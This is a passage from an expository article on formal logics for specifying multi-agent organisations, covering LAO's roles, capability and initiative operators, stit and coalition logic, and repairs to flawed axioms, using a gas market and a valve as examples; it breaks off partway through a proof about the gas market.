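# The formal logic of agent organisations: roles, objectives, delegation, hierarchies and networks

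## What does it mean to specify an organisation of agents formally?

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, which may be people, robots, computer programs or AI models, acting in a shared environment. Most such groups have an organisation in which some members hand out work, others do it, and the group as a whole has results to produce. People usually describe the organisation in prose or draw it as a chart of boxes and arrows. Specifying it formally means writing it down as a mathematical object made of sets, functions and relations, and pairing that object with a logical language in which every claim about the organisation is either true or false. Two such claims are "Every objective has some role in charge of it" and "If the manager's post disappears, nobody can give the shipper a task."

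In the 2000s, computer scientists proposed several languages for specifying organisations of agents formally. One of the broadest is the Logic for Agent Organizations (LAO), by Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (Dignum and Dignum, 2018) represents an organisation as a list of seven items: its agents, its roles, a record of which agent plays which role, an ordering of the roles by who can demand results from whom, the state of affairs the organisation wants, an assignment of objectives to roles, and a store of information open to every member. The content of each item can change over time.

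### Agents, roles and objectives

An agent, in this literature, is anything that can change some facts of its world by acting. Dignum and Dignum define agents by their capabilities, without modelling their inner workings. A role is a position in the organisation, considered apart from whoever fills it. In *From Agents to Organizations* (Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel, 2003), a role comprises the conditions an agent must satisfy to obtain it, the benefits it brings, and the responsibilities it carries. An organisational objective is a state of affairs that the organisation exists to bring about.

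The Dutch gas market, which Dignum and Dignum use as their worked example, shows why the distinction between agent and role matters. Before liberalisation, the market had four roles and the objective of providing gas. A state monopolist directed the other three: a trader who bought gas from producers, a shipper who moved it at high pressure, and a local transport manager who looked after capacity and flow. If the company shipping the gas went bankrupt and a rival took over its work, the agent would change, but the role of shipper and its subordination to the monopolist would not. Liberalisation, by contrast, abolished the role of monopolist. The other three parties kept all their capabilities, but nobody was in charge of providing gas any more or had the authority to direct the rest. More generally, Ferber and colleagues describe an organisational structure as what remains when individuals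 enter or leave, and a concrete organisation as one way of filling that structure.

Dignum and Dignum also separate the organisation's objectives from the goals of its members. These systems are often open, so agents built by other people can join and leave, and there is no guarantee that a new agent will share the organisation's objectives. Dignum and Dignum observe that in most cases only a few agents know the objectives, and that those agents may have no control over them.

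A specification must still link roles' objectives to agents' goals, or it would have no bearing on behaviour. *Foundations of Organizational Structures in Multiagent Systems* (Grossi, Dignum and colleagues, 2005) assumes that an agent enacting a role has the role's objectives among its goals. LAO makes a similar simplification, though Dignum and Dignum concede that real agents may choose otherwise because of their other commitments and preferences. The assumption is least plausible in the open systems that motivated the theory, where, according to *A Framework for Organization-Aware Agents* (Jensen, Dignum and Villadsen, 2017), diverse agents act on private goals.

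Organisations also differ from electronic institutions in how they treat objectives. An electronic institution is a set of rules governing how independent programs interact. In an online auction, for example, bidders pursue their own ends and need not know of any purpose behind the auction. No one assigns parts of an objective to anyone else, so a formal account of the auction doesn't need delegation, power or responsibility. According to Dignum and Dignum, the two also differ in their degree of control. An institution allows only actions that lead to a successful outcome, whereas members of an organisation can interfere with one another. A logic of organisations must therefore represent attempts, which may fail, as well as successful actions.

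These distinctions have become practical again because developers now put AI models to work in teams. Typically one model breaks a job into parts and hands them to others, which may come from a different maker and which the developer can swap for newer versions at any time. Developers often set up such a team by telling each model in ordinary language that it is the planner, the coder or the reviewer. These instructions define the roles about as precisely as an organisation chart does, and may leave open whether the coder can delegate its task, or which one decides when the planner and reviewer disagree. A model's goals are also hard to establish from outside, which is a reason to want a theory that can describe the team without referring to them. Only experiments can show whether models keep to the roles that a specification gives them.

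### What a chart leaves open

Grossi and colleagues complain that the literature on multi-agent systems described organisations informally, through tree-like drawings of points and lines that hide much. For example, a chart with an arrow from a director to a department head and another from the department head to a clerk doesn't show whether the director can give the clerk an order directly or must go through the department head. If a chart has arrows in both directions between two co-chairs, each may command the other, or the arrows may be a mistake. Two readers can interpret the same chart differently, but a programmer who has to build the system needs one interpretation.

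The chart's arrows become precise if we treat them as a mathematical relation, which is a set of ordered pairs. The relation "can give a task to" contains the pair (director, department head) but not the reverse pair. We can then answer the questions the chart left open by stating which of a few standard properties the relation has.

| Property | Condition on a relation R | Meaning when R is command | Dignum and Dignum's dependency relation | Grossi and colleagues' power relation |
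|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | R(x, x) for every x | every role commands itself | required | excluded |
| Irreflexive | R(x, x) for no x | no role commands itself | excluded | required |
| Transitive | R(x, y) and R(y, z) give R(x, z) | a superior's superior is a superior | required | optional |
| Symmetric | R(x, y) gives R(y, x) | all command is mutual | only in a "team" | optional |
| Antisymmetric | R(x, y) and R(y, x) give x = y | no two distinct roles command each other | not listed | optional |

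In LAO, then, the director can give the clerk a task. Dignum and Dignum note in a footnote that in reality orders may have to pass down the chain of command, and that their relation captures only the final distribution of tasks. They write the relation as ≤, where the role on the "smaller" side makes the demands.

The co-chairs are a harder case. Dignum and Dignum call their relation a poset (partially ordered set), but they list only reflexivity and transitivity as its properties, and a partial order is ordinarily antisymmetric too. Adding antisymmetry would not fix this, because in their model of the liberalised gas market the trader and the shipper can make demands on each other, and antisymmetry would force them to be the same role. The example only makes sense if the relation is a preorder, which need only be reflexive and transitive.

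Grossi and colleagues allow mutual command too, and remark that several roles at the top with power over one another form a sort of oligarchy. But because they define command as irreflexive, an organisation with mutual command cannot also have transitive command. If co-chair A commands B and B commands A, transitivity would imply that A commands A, which irreflexivity rules out.

A set of roles with a relation on it is also a directed graph, which consists of nodes joined by one-way arrows. A path is a sequence of distinct nodes in which each has an arrow to the next. A source is a node with a path to every other node. The indegree of a node is the number of arrows arriving at it, and its outdegree is the number leaving it. If we ignore the arrows from each role to itself, the monopolist in the old gas market is the only source and has outdegree three, while the trader, the shipper and the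 local transport manager each have indegree one. After liberalisation, the three remaining roles each have indegree two and outdegree two, and all are sources.

With these terms, Grossi and colleagues can show that the answer to one question about a chart affects the answers to others. If command is transitive in the example of the director, the department head and the clerk, the clerk's indegree rises from one to two, because there is now an arrow directly from the director. The clerk can then receive conflicting orders. In a taller organisation, so can everyone more than one level below the source.

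### Worlds, futures and operators

A graph of roles describes who may direct whom at one moment. To state what an organisation will achieve, or might fail to achieve, a logic must also represent change. The usual approach starts with possible worlds, each of which is a complete statement of which facts hold.

A simple model of the gas market needs only three worlds to track two facts, that the gas has a buyer (B) and that it has reached the customers (D). Neither fact holds in w₀, only B holds in w₁, and both hold in w₂. Arrows between worlds, called transitions, show what can happen next. From w₀, the deal may go through, leading to w₁, or fall through, leading back to w₀. From w₁ the only transition leads to w₂, and w₂ leads only to itself. Time branches at w₀ because it has more than one future. Each endless walk along the arrows is a path, which represents one way history could go.

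LAO uses CTL\*, a standard logic of branching time with two kinds of operator. One kind ranges over paths: A means "on all paths from here" and E means "on at least one path from here". The other kind describes a single path: X means "at the next step", F "eventually", G "always from now on" and U "until". At w₀, EF D is true because on some path the gas eventually reaches the customers. AF D is false because the deal might keep falling through for ever. At w₁, AF D is true, and it becomes true at w₀ as well if the transition from w₀ to itself is deleted. A guarantee in such a logic is therefore only as reliable as the model's list of transitions. Dignum and Dignum abbreviate AF to a diamond, ◇, which in many other logics means only "possibly". In LAO it has the much stronger meaning that the result will come about sooner or later whatever happens.

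Expressions like these are modal operators. Placed in front of a sentence, a modal operator forms a new sentence whose truth depends on other worlds as well as the present one. For a theory of organisations, the useful step is to attach an agent's name to the operator. *The logic of unwitting collective agency* (Sergot, 2008) shows why with an example. Two agents stand at either end of a table with a vase on it. One lifts its end, the other does not, the table tilts, and the vase falls and breaks. There are at least four views of who broke the vase: the agent that lifted, the agent that failed to lift, both together, or neither. A language that can only express "the vase is broken" cannot distinguish these views. With an operator Eₐ, which means "agent a sees to it that" and is distinct from the path expression E, each view becomes a different sentence. In LAO, each transition is labelled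 with the names of the agents that influence it, and these labels determine whether such sentences are true.

### Where the theory comes from

The contrast between hierarchies and networks goes back to *The Management of Innovation* (Burns and Stalker, 1961), a book on industrial firms that describes two systems of management. The mechanistic system, with narrow tasks and orders from above, suits stable conditions. The organic system, in which people continually redefine their tasks by dealing with one another, suits changing conditions. The book lists eleven characteristics of each system, and only the sixth in each list concerns the structure of control, authority and communication, which is hierarchic in the mechanistic system and a network in the organic one. Dignum and Dignum credit Burns and Stalker with distinguishing hierarchies from networks, then define the two types formally by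 how each distributes objectives and command among its roles.

That step leaves out much of the original. Burns and Stalker called the two systems "a polarity, not a dichotomy". They recognised intermediate stages and found that a firm frequently runs on both systems at once. Organic firms also remain stratified by seniority, although whoever proves best informed is supposed to take the lead in a decision. Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer (2018) argue in *Dusty Books?* that management scholars have misread the book in much the same way, as a classification of forms, and that its real subject is how hard it is for an organisation to change. The firms Burns and Stalker studied were part of an attempt to build an electronics industry in Scotland and northern England after the Second World War, and some were trying to switch from making wooden railway ties to computer components.

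The logic has separate origins in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* lists Stig Kanger among the subject's modern founders and credits his students Ingmar Pörn and Lars Lindahl with developing his work. Their tradition belongs to a family of theories that *Action Theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) classifies as identifying an action with its result. In these theories, one writes that an agent brings it about that the gas is in the pipeline, without mentioning valves or contracts. Dynamic logic and its variants, the rival family, also specify the means. Dignum and Dignum chose the results-based approach because an organisation can observe what its members achieve but not how they decide. Grossi and colleagues chose dynamic logic because they wanted to reason about the specific actions of delegating, informing and monitoring.

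Around 2000, researchers in multi-agent systems began to bring such ideas into software. Ferber and colleagues argue that designers had until then concentrated on the mental states of single agents, and that the common standards let any agent talk to any other. The resulting systems were hard to secure, and their overall behaviour was hard to predict. They proposed organisation-centred systems instead, based on three principles under which both an ant colony and a company count as organisations. The designer specifies what a system should do but not how, assumes nothing about what goes on inside an agent, and divides the agents into groups whose internal workings outsiders cannot see.

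LAO grew out of this movement. A technical report, *Towards formal semantics for reorganization* (Dignum and Dignum, 2006), was about how organisations adapt. The logic followed in a workshop paper, *A Logic for Agent Organizations* (Dignum and Dignum, 2007), which had no roles, so agents depended directly on other agents. The revised logic, published in the journal article *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (Dignum and Dignum, 2011), added roles. This version has circulated openly since 2018.

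### What LAO covers

Dignum and Dignum measure their logic against a list of what a realistic formal model of organisations should be able to do. The list had eleven entries in 2007 and has twelve in the later version.

| A formal model should | 2007 version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. represent what agents can do and are doing, without a list of their specific actions | yes | yes |
| 2. accept that each agent's capabilities are limited | yes | yes |
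| 3. represent the ability and activity of groups | yes | yes |
| 4. deal with time, including the time that actions take | yes | yes |
| 5. represent being responsible for a result | yes | yes |
| 6. connect the organisation's objectives with the activity of agents | yes | yes |
| 7. describe the organisation in terms of roles | no | yes |
| 8. relate roles to the agents that enact them | no | yes |
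| 9. reason about workflows and the order of tasks | not on the list | no |
| 10. represent change in the organisation and its membership | no | no |
| 11. deal with limited resources and costs | no | no |
| 12. deal with norms and their violation | no | no |

Some concepts marked "yes" in this table are treated only partially. Dignum and Dignum openly reduce responsibility to the initiative to do something about a task, and treat several other concepts as placeholders for richer theories that could be added later. They had published on norms, delegation and responsibility separately, but judged a logic that combined the full theories too complex to build in one step.

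The four gaps are visible in the gas market example. The model records that buying, transporting and locally distributing gas together amount to providing it, but it has no account of workflow, so no rule requires the buying to come first. In the published run of the example, the three attempts take place at later moments in no fixed order. The model has separate descriptions of the market before and after liberalisation but none of the transition, although the transition was the reason for choosing the case. Dignum and Dignum took up change in later work, including *A Formal Semantics for Agent (Re)Organization* (2012). The model also leaves out costs, so it cannot represent a difference in price between two ways of getting gas to the customers.

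The lack of norms in LAO matters most for questions of blame. If a role is in charge of an objective, some agent playing that role will eventually attempt it or attempt to put another role in charge. LAO therefore cannot describe an organisation in which the only agent in charge of an objective neglects it. Dignum and Dignum mention a weaker rule that would allow this, under which the agent has an obligation to act but may violate it, and they leave it for future work.

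## How does a logic say what an agent or a group can do?

In LAO, the benefit of having a role in charge of an objective depends on what counts as an attempt, and therefore on what agents can do. Surveying the literature for the 2007 version of LAO, Dignum and Dignum found "ability" used to mean competence, favourable conditions, both together, and even permission. A harbour pilot on leave, for example, is competent to bring in a tanker but has no opportunity to do so. LAO has separate operators for the stages between competence and success.

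### Five operators

The operators depend on two parts of the model. The first lists, for each agent and each world, the facts the agent controls, meaning those it can make true or false. The second labels each transition with the agents that influence it. In their 2006 forerunner of LAO, Dignum and Dignum derived these labels from the lists of controlled facts. A transition was labelled with an agent if it changed at least one fact the agent controlled, or changed nothing. LAO takes the labels as given.

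A setting is any consistent combination of controlled facts and their negations. For someone who controls a valve and a pump, "the valve is open and the pump is off" is a setting. In the following definitions, φ stands for any sentence.

| Formula | Condition for truth at world w | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cₐφ | φ is false at some world other than w, and some setting of the facts a controls logically implies φ | a is capable of φ |
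| Gₐφ | Cₐφ holds, and at least one transition from w that a influences leads to a world where φ is true | a has the ability to bring about φ |
| Hₐφ | Gₐφ holds, and every transition from w that a influences leads to a world where φ is true | a attempts φ |
| ICₐ | a influences every transition from w | a is in control |
| Eₐφ | Hₐφ and ICₐ both hold | a sees to it that φ |

Seeing to it therefore implies attempting, which implies ability, which implies capability. The first condition on capability excludes tautologies, so no agent counts as making it true that the valve is either open or shut.

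### An attempt that fails

Suppose an attendant (a) controls a valve, and a safety program (s) controls both the valve and a pump. Let p mean that the valve is open and q that the pump is running. There are four worlds: neither fact holds in w₀, only p in w₁, only q in w₂, and both in w₃. Three transitions leave w₀:

- to w₁, with the label a: the attendant opens the valve;
- to w₂, with the label s: the program holds the valve shut and starts the pump;
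- back to w₀, with the label s: the program holds the valve shut and leaves the pump off.

These are the results at w₀.

| Agent and result | Capable (C) | Able (G) | Attempts (H) | Sees to it (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attendant, valve open | yes | yes | yes | no |
| attendant, pump running | no | no | no | no |
| program, valve shut | yes | yes | yes | no |
| program, pump running | yes | yes | no | no |
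| program, valve open | yes | no | no | no |

The attendant attempts to open the valve because the only transition with its label leads to an open valve. It isn't in control, because the program influences the other two transitions. If history continues to w₂, the attendant has tried and failed. The attendant and the program are attempting opposite results at the same time, which LAO permits. But two agents can't both see to opposite results, because if one agent sees to it that φ, φ is true in every next world and no other agent has the ability to bring about its negation.

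Under Dignum and Dignum's definitions, an attempt can fail without interference from another agent, because the definitions allow transitions with no label. For example, if we add an unlabelled transition on which rust jams the valve, the attendant still attempts to open it and may fail. They write, more narrowly, that an attempt fails only when another agent interferes.

Incompetence, by contrast, can never cause an attempt to fail, because attempting requires capability. Dignum and Dignum defend this with the example of a university that lets a sociology lecturer teach a class on nuclear physics. If the class goes badly, they would not call it a serious attempt, whatever the lecturer intended, because an organisation can judge only outward behaviour. LAO therefore cannot describe an organisation that gives a job to an agent who sincerely tries but is incapable of doing it.

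### Why begin with capability?

Earlier logics of action start from success, taking "a brings it about that φ" as basic and adding the principle that whoever brings something about is able to do so. The best-known modern version is by the philosopher Dag Elgesem. Troquard says in *Reasoning about coalitional agency and ability in the logics of “bringing-it-about”* that the only sure evidence of an ability in Elgesem's logic is its exercise. Elgesem's example is Bob Beamon, who jumped 8.90 metres at the 1968 Olympics and so had the ability that day, even if he could never do it again. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, by contrast, held that an agent with an ability must succeed whenever it tries.

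Dignum and Dignum accept the principle that anyone who has done something could do it, but find it "pretty uninteresting" because it is obvious. An organisation needs to know in advance when an agent's capability will lead to success. In LAO, it does so when the agent influences every possible next step and all of those steps have the desired result.

This approach takes more work from the modeller, who must list what each agent controls before anyone has acted. When the agents are programs that other people have built, the modeller may have to guess. Troquard suggests that a repository of web services could use the evidence-based notion here, recording which requests each service has fulfilled and recommending that service for similar requests later. The two approaches can be combined by using the record of past successes as the list of capabilities that LAO needs.

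Dignum and Dignum also treat time differently from the earlier tradition. In Elgesem's logic, if a brings it about that φ, then φ is true at that same moment, so "the valve is shut and the attendant sees to it that the valve is open" is a contradiction. In LAO the result comes one transition later, according to the axiom Eₐφ → Xφ. If we delete the program's two transitions from w₀, the attendant is in control there and ¬p ∧ Eₐp is true, meaning that the valve is shut and the attendant is making it open. EₐEₐp means that at the next step the attendant will see to it that the valve is open the step after, so it is not equivalent to Eₐp.

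Every action takes exactly one step, whether it is a click or a three-month shipment. To represent an action that takes longer, a modeller has to divide it into stages and supply a fact for each stage.

### Groups and organisations

A group controls every fact that at least one member controls, and influences every transition that at least one member influences. The other operators work as before on the pooled facts and transitions. If one agent controls p and another controls q, neither is capable of p ∧ q, but the pair is. Dignum and Dignum call a group's capability joint when no smaller part of the group has it.

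In the 2007 version, a group was in control only if all its members influenced every transition, so it could lose control by gaining a member. The 2018 version requires only that at least one member influence each transition. Under this definition, the attendant and the program are in control at w₀ as a pair, although neither is alone. The pair does not attempt to open the valve, because its transitions include those on which the program holds the valve shut. But the pair does see to it that the valve is not open while the pump is running, since none of the three transitions leads to w₃.

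An organisation is capable of φ if some group of its members is, whether or not the task would reach that group. Dignum and Dignum illustrated this in 2007 with a military exercise that had two search-and-rescue units and two mine-clearing units. A base commander with one unit of each kind can carry out a rescue and clear mines, but cannot carry out two rescues until the second rescue unit joins.

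The definition of group capability in the 2018 text does not give this result. For a single agent, a setting has to imply φ as a matter of logic. For a group, the text requires only that the conditional "if ψ then φ", where ψ is the setting, hold in the current world. In classical logic a conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so the requirement is almost empty:

1. Suppose the group controls a fact p.
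2. In the current world either p or ¬p is false. Let ψ be the false one.
3. "If ψ then φ" is then true in the current world, whatever φ is.
4. The group is therefore capable of every φ that is false in at least one world.

By this definition, the base commander's organisation is capable of two rescues before the second unit arrives, of calm seas, and even of a contradiction. The attendant is capable of running the pump as a group of one but not as an individual. No group of two or more has joint capability, because any member who controls a fact is already capable of as much as the whole group. Dignum and Dignum call an organisation "successful" if, for each objective, it has the capability and some role has the initiative, but with capability defined this way, the first condition excludes almost nothing.

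The 2007 version does not have this flaw but reaches the same result because it allows contradictory settings, such as "the valve is open and the valve is shut". A contradiction implies everything, so any agent that controls even one fact is capable of everything except tautologies.

We can repair the 2018 definition by requiring the conditional to hold in every world of the model. The base commander is then incapable of two rescues, as long as the model includes worlds in which the first unit succeeds and the second does not. The setting must also be true in at least one world, because otherwise a setting that the model rules out would again imply everything.

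Reusing the stricter single-agent condition would work less well. In the gas market, buying, transporting and locally distributing gas count as providing it by a rule of the market, not of logic. Under the single-agent condition, the trader, the shipper and the local transport manager would therefore be incapable of providing gas together, whereas the repaired definition makes them capable if the rule holds in every world of the model. The text's separate definition for groups of agents playing roles needs a second repair, because it takes the setting from one member's facts instead of the pool.

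The single-agent definition has a smaller flaw, in the words "other than w". In a model with one lamp and two worlds, one with the lamp off and one with it on, an agent who controls the lamp should be able to keep it off when it is already off. The definition says the agent can only turn it on, because there is no other world in which it is off. The group definition omits these words, and the single-agent definition should too.

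### Do capabilities combine?

Dignum and Dignum list axioms for their operators but omit most proofs, on the ground that the axioms follow directly from the definitions. Axiom A4 is (Cₐφ ∧ Cₐψ) → Cₐ(φ ∧ ψ), which means that an agent capable of two results is capable of both together. The attendant is a counterexample, because it is capable of opening the valve and capable of shutting it, but no consistent setting makes the valve both open and shut. The axiom was true in 2007, when Dignum and Dignum allowed contradictory settings, and became false when they excluded them.

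A4 still fails when it is limited to pairs of results that are consistent with each other. At w₂, where the pump is running, the attendant is capable of "the valve is open or the pump is running", because it can open the valve. It is also capable of "the valve is shut or the pump is running", because it can shut the valve. Together these two results imply that the pump is running, which the attendant is not capable of. A4 does hold for sentences built from facts with "and", "or" and "not" if the two sentences have no fact in common.

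The same pair of results refutes the corresponding principles for attempting (axiom A5) and seeing to it (theorem T1). Suppose the only transition from w₂ leads to w₃ with the attendant's label, so the attendant opens the valve while the pump keeps running. By the definitions, the attendant sees to each result but not to their conjunction. Oddly, the attendant sees to "the valve is shut or the pump is running" by opening the valve. This satisfies the definition because the attendant could have secured that result by shutting the valve, and the result holds anyway because the pump is running.

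The definitions of H and E don't require the result to come from what the agent did. We could require this by demanding a single setting that implies φ and is true in every world the agent's transitions lead to. With this change, A5 and T1 become true, because two settings that are true in the same world can always be combined.

Axiom A9 causes a more serious problem. Under A9, an agent able to bring about φ ∧ ψ is able to bring about each part. But p is equivalent to p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q), and the rules allow us to substitute equivalent sentences. An agent able to bring about p would then be able to bring about q ∨ ¬q, which theorem T6 rules out. The printed axioms therefore imply that no agent has any ability, and so that no agent ever attempts or sees to anything. The definitions don't imply this. Limiting A9 to cases in which each part is false in some other world fixes the problem.

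### Power against opposition

Coalition logic, which Marc Pauly introduced in 2001, has an axiom about combining powers that avoids the problem with A4. In *What groups do, can do, and know they can do*, Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2009) state that if two coalitions have no members in common, and one can ensure φ and the other ψ, then together they can ensure both. The coalitions must not share members because a single coalition's two powers may require different choices, and it can make only one.

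A group k can ensure φ at the next step, written ⟨⟨k⟩⟩Xφ, if its members have some combination of choices after which φ holds at that step, whatever everyone else chooses. To apply this to the valve, we need to know the outcome of each combination of everyone's choices.

| | Program blocks | Program stands by |
|---|---|---|
| Attendant pulls the lever | valve shut | valve open |
| Attendant waits | valve shut | valve shut |

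The attendant cannot open the valve alone, because the program might block. The program can keep it shut but cannot open it alone, because the attendant might wait. Together they can open it. A designer who needs a guarantee will want to know what each agent or group can ensure, but no operator in LAO expresses this. Gₐφ is too weak, because it requires only one favourable transition. Eₐφ is too strong, because it describes what the agent is doing, not what it could do.

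Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) extends the idea from single choices to strategies, which are plans for a series of choices. For example, ATL can express that the program has a strategy for keeping the valve shut until the pump is running. But neither logic can express that the attendant tried and failed, because their formulas describe what groups could ensure, not what anyone does.

Dignum and Dignum's main objection is that approaches based on ATL assume exactly one agent controls each fact. The objection applies to one system, the coalition logic of propositional control (CL-PC), in which an agent's powers consist in setting its own facts. Coalition logic and ATL in general don't need the assumption, and the table above describes a valve that two agents can affect. *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2014) explains that the assumption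 keeps things simple, and extends CL-PC so that agents can transfer control of facts to one another. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2013) writes the assumption as explicit formulas that must be added to a more general logic to obtain CL-PC.

CL-PC also has a weaker notion of ability, in which everything outside the group's control stays as it is. Suppose one agent controls the valve, another controls the pump, and the pump is running. The first agent has the ability in CL-PC to bring it about that the valve is open and the pump is running. It lacks this power in coalition logic, because the second agent could stop the pump, and it also lacks the capability in LAO.

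None of these notions requires the agent to know what to do. Someone at a combination lock can enter the sequence that opens it, and may know that such a sequence exists without knowing which one it is. Broersen and colleagues show that the standard way of adding knowledge to ATL cannot express this difference, and construct a logic that can. LAO represents the organisation's knowledge but not each agent's, and Dignum and Dignum accept that an agent may attempt something without knowing that it is capable of it.

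### Choice

The logic of Broersen and colleagues belongs to the stit ("seeing to it that") family. In stit, an agent's options at a moment divide the possible outcomes into separate sets, one for each option, and the agent sees to whatever is true in every outcome in the set it chooses.

An example from Grossi and colleagues has seven outcomes: w, u, v, r, s, t and z. One agent's choice narrows them to w, u and v, and the other's narrows them to u, v, s and z. Together, the two choices leave only u and v. If a sentence is true only at u and v, the pair sees to it that the sentence is true, but neither agent does so alone.

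A transition in LAO carries the name of an agent but does not show which of the agent's options it belongs to. If the attendant may either open the valve or leave it shut, and influences both transitions, then by LAO's definition it attempts neither result. To represent the decision, a modeller needs one world in which the attendant has decided to open the valve and another in which it has not. LAO identifies each world with the set of facts that hold in it, so these two worlds must differ in some fact, and the modeller has to add the decision itself as a fact. (Dignum and Dignum's own illustration breaks this rule by using five worlds for two facts.)

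LAO's operator E also describes only what is unavoidable. If an agent sees to it that φ, then φ is true in every possible next world. In stit, by contrast, the program that blocks the lever sees to it that the valve stays shut, even though it could have done nothing. Deliberative stit, a well-known version, requires that the result could have failed to occur. LAO's E can never satisfy that condition, which is a serious limitation if we want to hold agents accountable for what they could have avoided.

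Without temporal operators, ordinary stit has the same difficulty as Elgesem's logic, because whatever an agent sees to is already true. It also requires agents' choices to be independent, so that every combination of choices is possible. If two drivers want the last lorry, "take the lorry" cannot be an option for both, so the modeller has to describe their options as trying to take it. LAO does not require independence, and it has an operator for attempts.

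Broersen and colleagues solve the first problem by adding a "next" operator, X, to stit. "The group could ensure φ at the next step" becomes ◇[k]Xφ, where ◇ means "possibly" and [k] means "group k sees to it that". This translation reproduces coalition logic, and the same language can also describe what the group is actually doing. For the valve that two agents can affect, the notions of "can" compare as follows.

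| Expression | What it requires | Can the attendant open the valve? |
|---|---|---|
| Cₐp (LAO) | control of facts that settle the matter | yes |
| Gₐp (LAO) | also one transition under its influence that leads there | yes |
| ability in CL-PC | success if all other facts stay fixed | not expressible, as the valve has two controllers |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xp (coalition logic, ATL) | a choice that succeeds whatever others do | no |
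| ◇[a]Xp (stit with "next") | the same | no |

More recently, Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, combined stit with "next", "until" and a separate "ought" for each agent. They treat an agent's legal power as ◇[a]Xφ, where φ is a statement about obligations. For example, if someone offers to sell you a phone, you have the power to make it so that at the next step you ought to pay and the seller ought to hand it over. The definition needs "next" because in their models no one can change what anyone ought to do at the present moment. "Until" lets them express a borrower's duty to pay interest until the loan is repaid. Rong and Ding admit that the choice of one step is somewhat arbitrary, since the ability to bring about an effect two steps away may also be a power.

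Their logic thus has choice, obligations that an agent may violate, and the delayed action that Dignum and Dignum found missing from earlier work. Rong and Ding also prove that their axioms are sound and complete, meaning that exactly the valid sentences follow from them, whereas Dignum and Dignum leave completeness for a separate paper. But the language has operators only for single agents and for all agents together. It can express that one clerk could commit the buyer to pay, but not that the three clerks of a sales department could do so together, and it has no roles for describing the department.

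## How are roles tied to agents and to objectives?

LAO adds the seven-item list from the first section to its model of agents and transitions in order to describe posts such as those in a sales department. Dignum and Dignum fill in the list for the Dutch gas market before liberalisation as follows.

| Item | What it records | Entry for the gas market |
|---|---|---|
| As | the members | m, t, s and l |
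| R | the roles | monopolist, trader, shipper, local transport manager |
| rea | which agent plays which role | m is the monopolist, t the trader, s the shipper, l the local transport manager |
| ≤ | which role can demand results from which | the monopolist from each of the other three |
| D | the facts that the organisation wants to be true | gas is provided |
| Obj | the facts that each role has to bring about | monopolist: gas is provided; trader: gas is bought; shipper: gas is transported; local transport manager: gas flows locally |
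| K | information open to every member | if gas is bought, is transported and flows locally, it is provided |

The model lists the agents' capabilities separately: t can buy gas, s can transport it and l can make it flow locally. It lists none for m, which only directs the others. The organisation has only one fact as its objective, so buying, transporting and local flow are objectives of roles but not of the organisation. Each role in this market has one agent, but LAO also allows an agent to play several roles and several agents to share a role.

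The seventh item, K, consists of two sets of facts, those known to be true and those known to be false, and a fact in neither set is unknown. The market's entry for K doesn't fit this definition because it is an "if... then" rule, not a fact. Dignum and Dignum introduced K to describe organisations in which an agent has a capability that nobody knows about, so the task never reaches that agent. But "the shipper is capable of transporting gas" isn't a fact in their sense either. A modeller can avoid this problem by adding a separate fact for each such piece of information.

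### What a role requires and what it confers

LAO links roles to capabilities through three sets of facts: those an agent controls by itself, those it must control to play a given role, and those it controls while playing the role. The first set must include the second, and the third must include the first. Suppose the shipper's role requires control of a compressor station and confers control of the pipeline's booking system. A company that doesn't control a compressor station can't be the shipper, and a company that becomes the shipper gains control of the booking system and keeps control of everything it controlled before.

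A role in LAO can therefore add to an agent's capabilities but never remove any. Many real posts do both, as when a judge has to give up a business. Because the requirement applies in every world, an agent stops playing a role as soon as it loses a capability the role requires. For example, if the shipper's compressor station burns down, the market has no shipper until another company takes over.

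Once an agent has a role, LAO attributes its actions to the role as well. The label on a transition becomes a pair, such as (s, shipper), and Hₛ,ₛₕᵢₚₚₑᵣφ means that s attempts φ as the shipper. Dignum and Dignum assume that agents never act outside a role. They mention that a special role called "agent", which anyone could play, would allow private actions, but they don't develop the idea.

### In charge and initiative

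A role is in charge of a fact if the sixth item, Obj, assigns the fact to it, and in charge of "φ and ψ" if it is in charge of both φ and ψ. LAO does not allow negations here, because wanting a fact to be false and not wanting it to be true would look the same in a plain set of facts. A role can therefore be in charge of preventing leaks only if the modeller adds a positive fact such as "the network is tight".

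Being in charge is only an entry in a list. Dignum and Dignum connect it to behaviour through the notion of initiative. A role r has the initiative for φ, written Iᵣφ, if

- some agent a plays r now, and
- on every path, a will at some moment attempt φ in role r, or attempt to put some role q in charge of φ.

Dignum and Dignum then require every model to satisfy axiom A25: if r is in charge of φ, then Iᵣφ. With this axiom, LAO assumes that agents obey their roles. They don't derive A25 from anything about the agents.

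The definition has three repairable flaws. First, q can be the same role as r, although the informal explanation is about "another role". An agent whose role is in charge of φ is capable of putting in charge any role it can make demands on, and every role in LAO can make demands on itself. Suppose the shipper does nothing about transporting gas, but its role is still in charge of transport after every step it influences. The shipper then counts under the definition as attempting to put its own role in charge, so it has the initiative. We can exclude this case by requiring q to differ from r.

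The second flaw undermines the separation of roles from agents. Suppose the shipping company goes bankrupt on Monday, a rival takes over the role on Wednesday, and the rival ships the gas on Thursday. On Tuesday nobody plays the shipper, so the role has no initiative, but it is still in charge of transporting gas. A25 rules this out. It also rules out the situation on the Sunday before, because the agent that plays the role then is not the one that later makes the attempt. The solution is to require that on every path there will be a moment at which some agent plays r and attempts φ, or attempts to put another role in charge of it. The role can then be vacant or pass to another agent before the attempt.

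The third flaw is in the version for groups of roles. A group of roles Z has the initiative if there is a set of agents U whose members all meet certain conditions. If U is empty, the conditions hold trivially, so any group of roles has the initiative for anything. The definition must therefore require U to contain at least one agent.

### Two proofs about the gas market

Dignum and Dignum call an organisation well-defined if, for everything it desires, some role has the initiative. They prove that the gas market is well-defined in four steps:

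1. The organisation desires that gas is provided (from D).
2. The monopolist is in charge of providing gas (from Obj).
3. If a role is in charge of a result, it has the initiative for it (A25).
4. The monopolist therefore has the initiative for providing gas.

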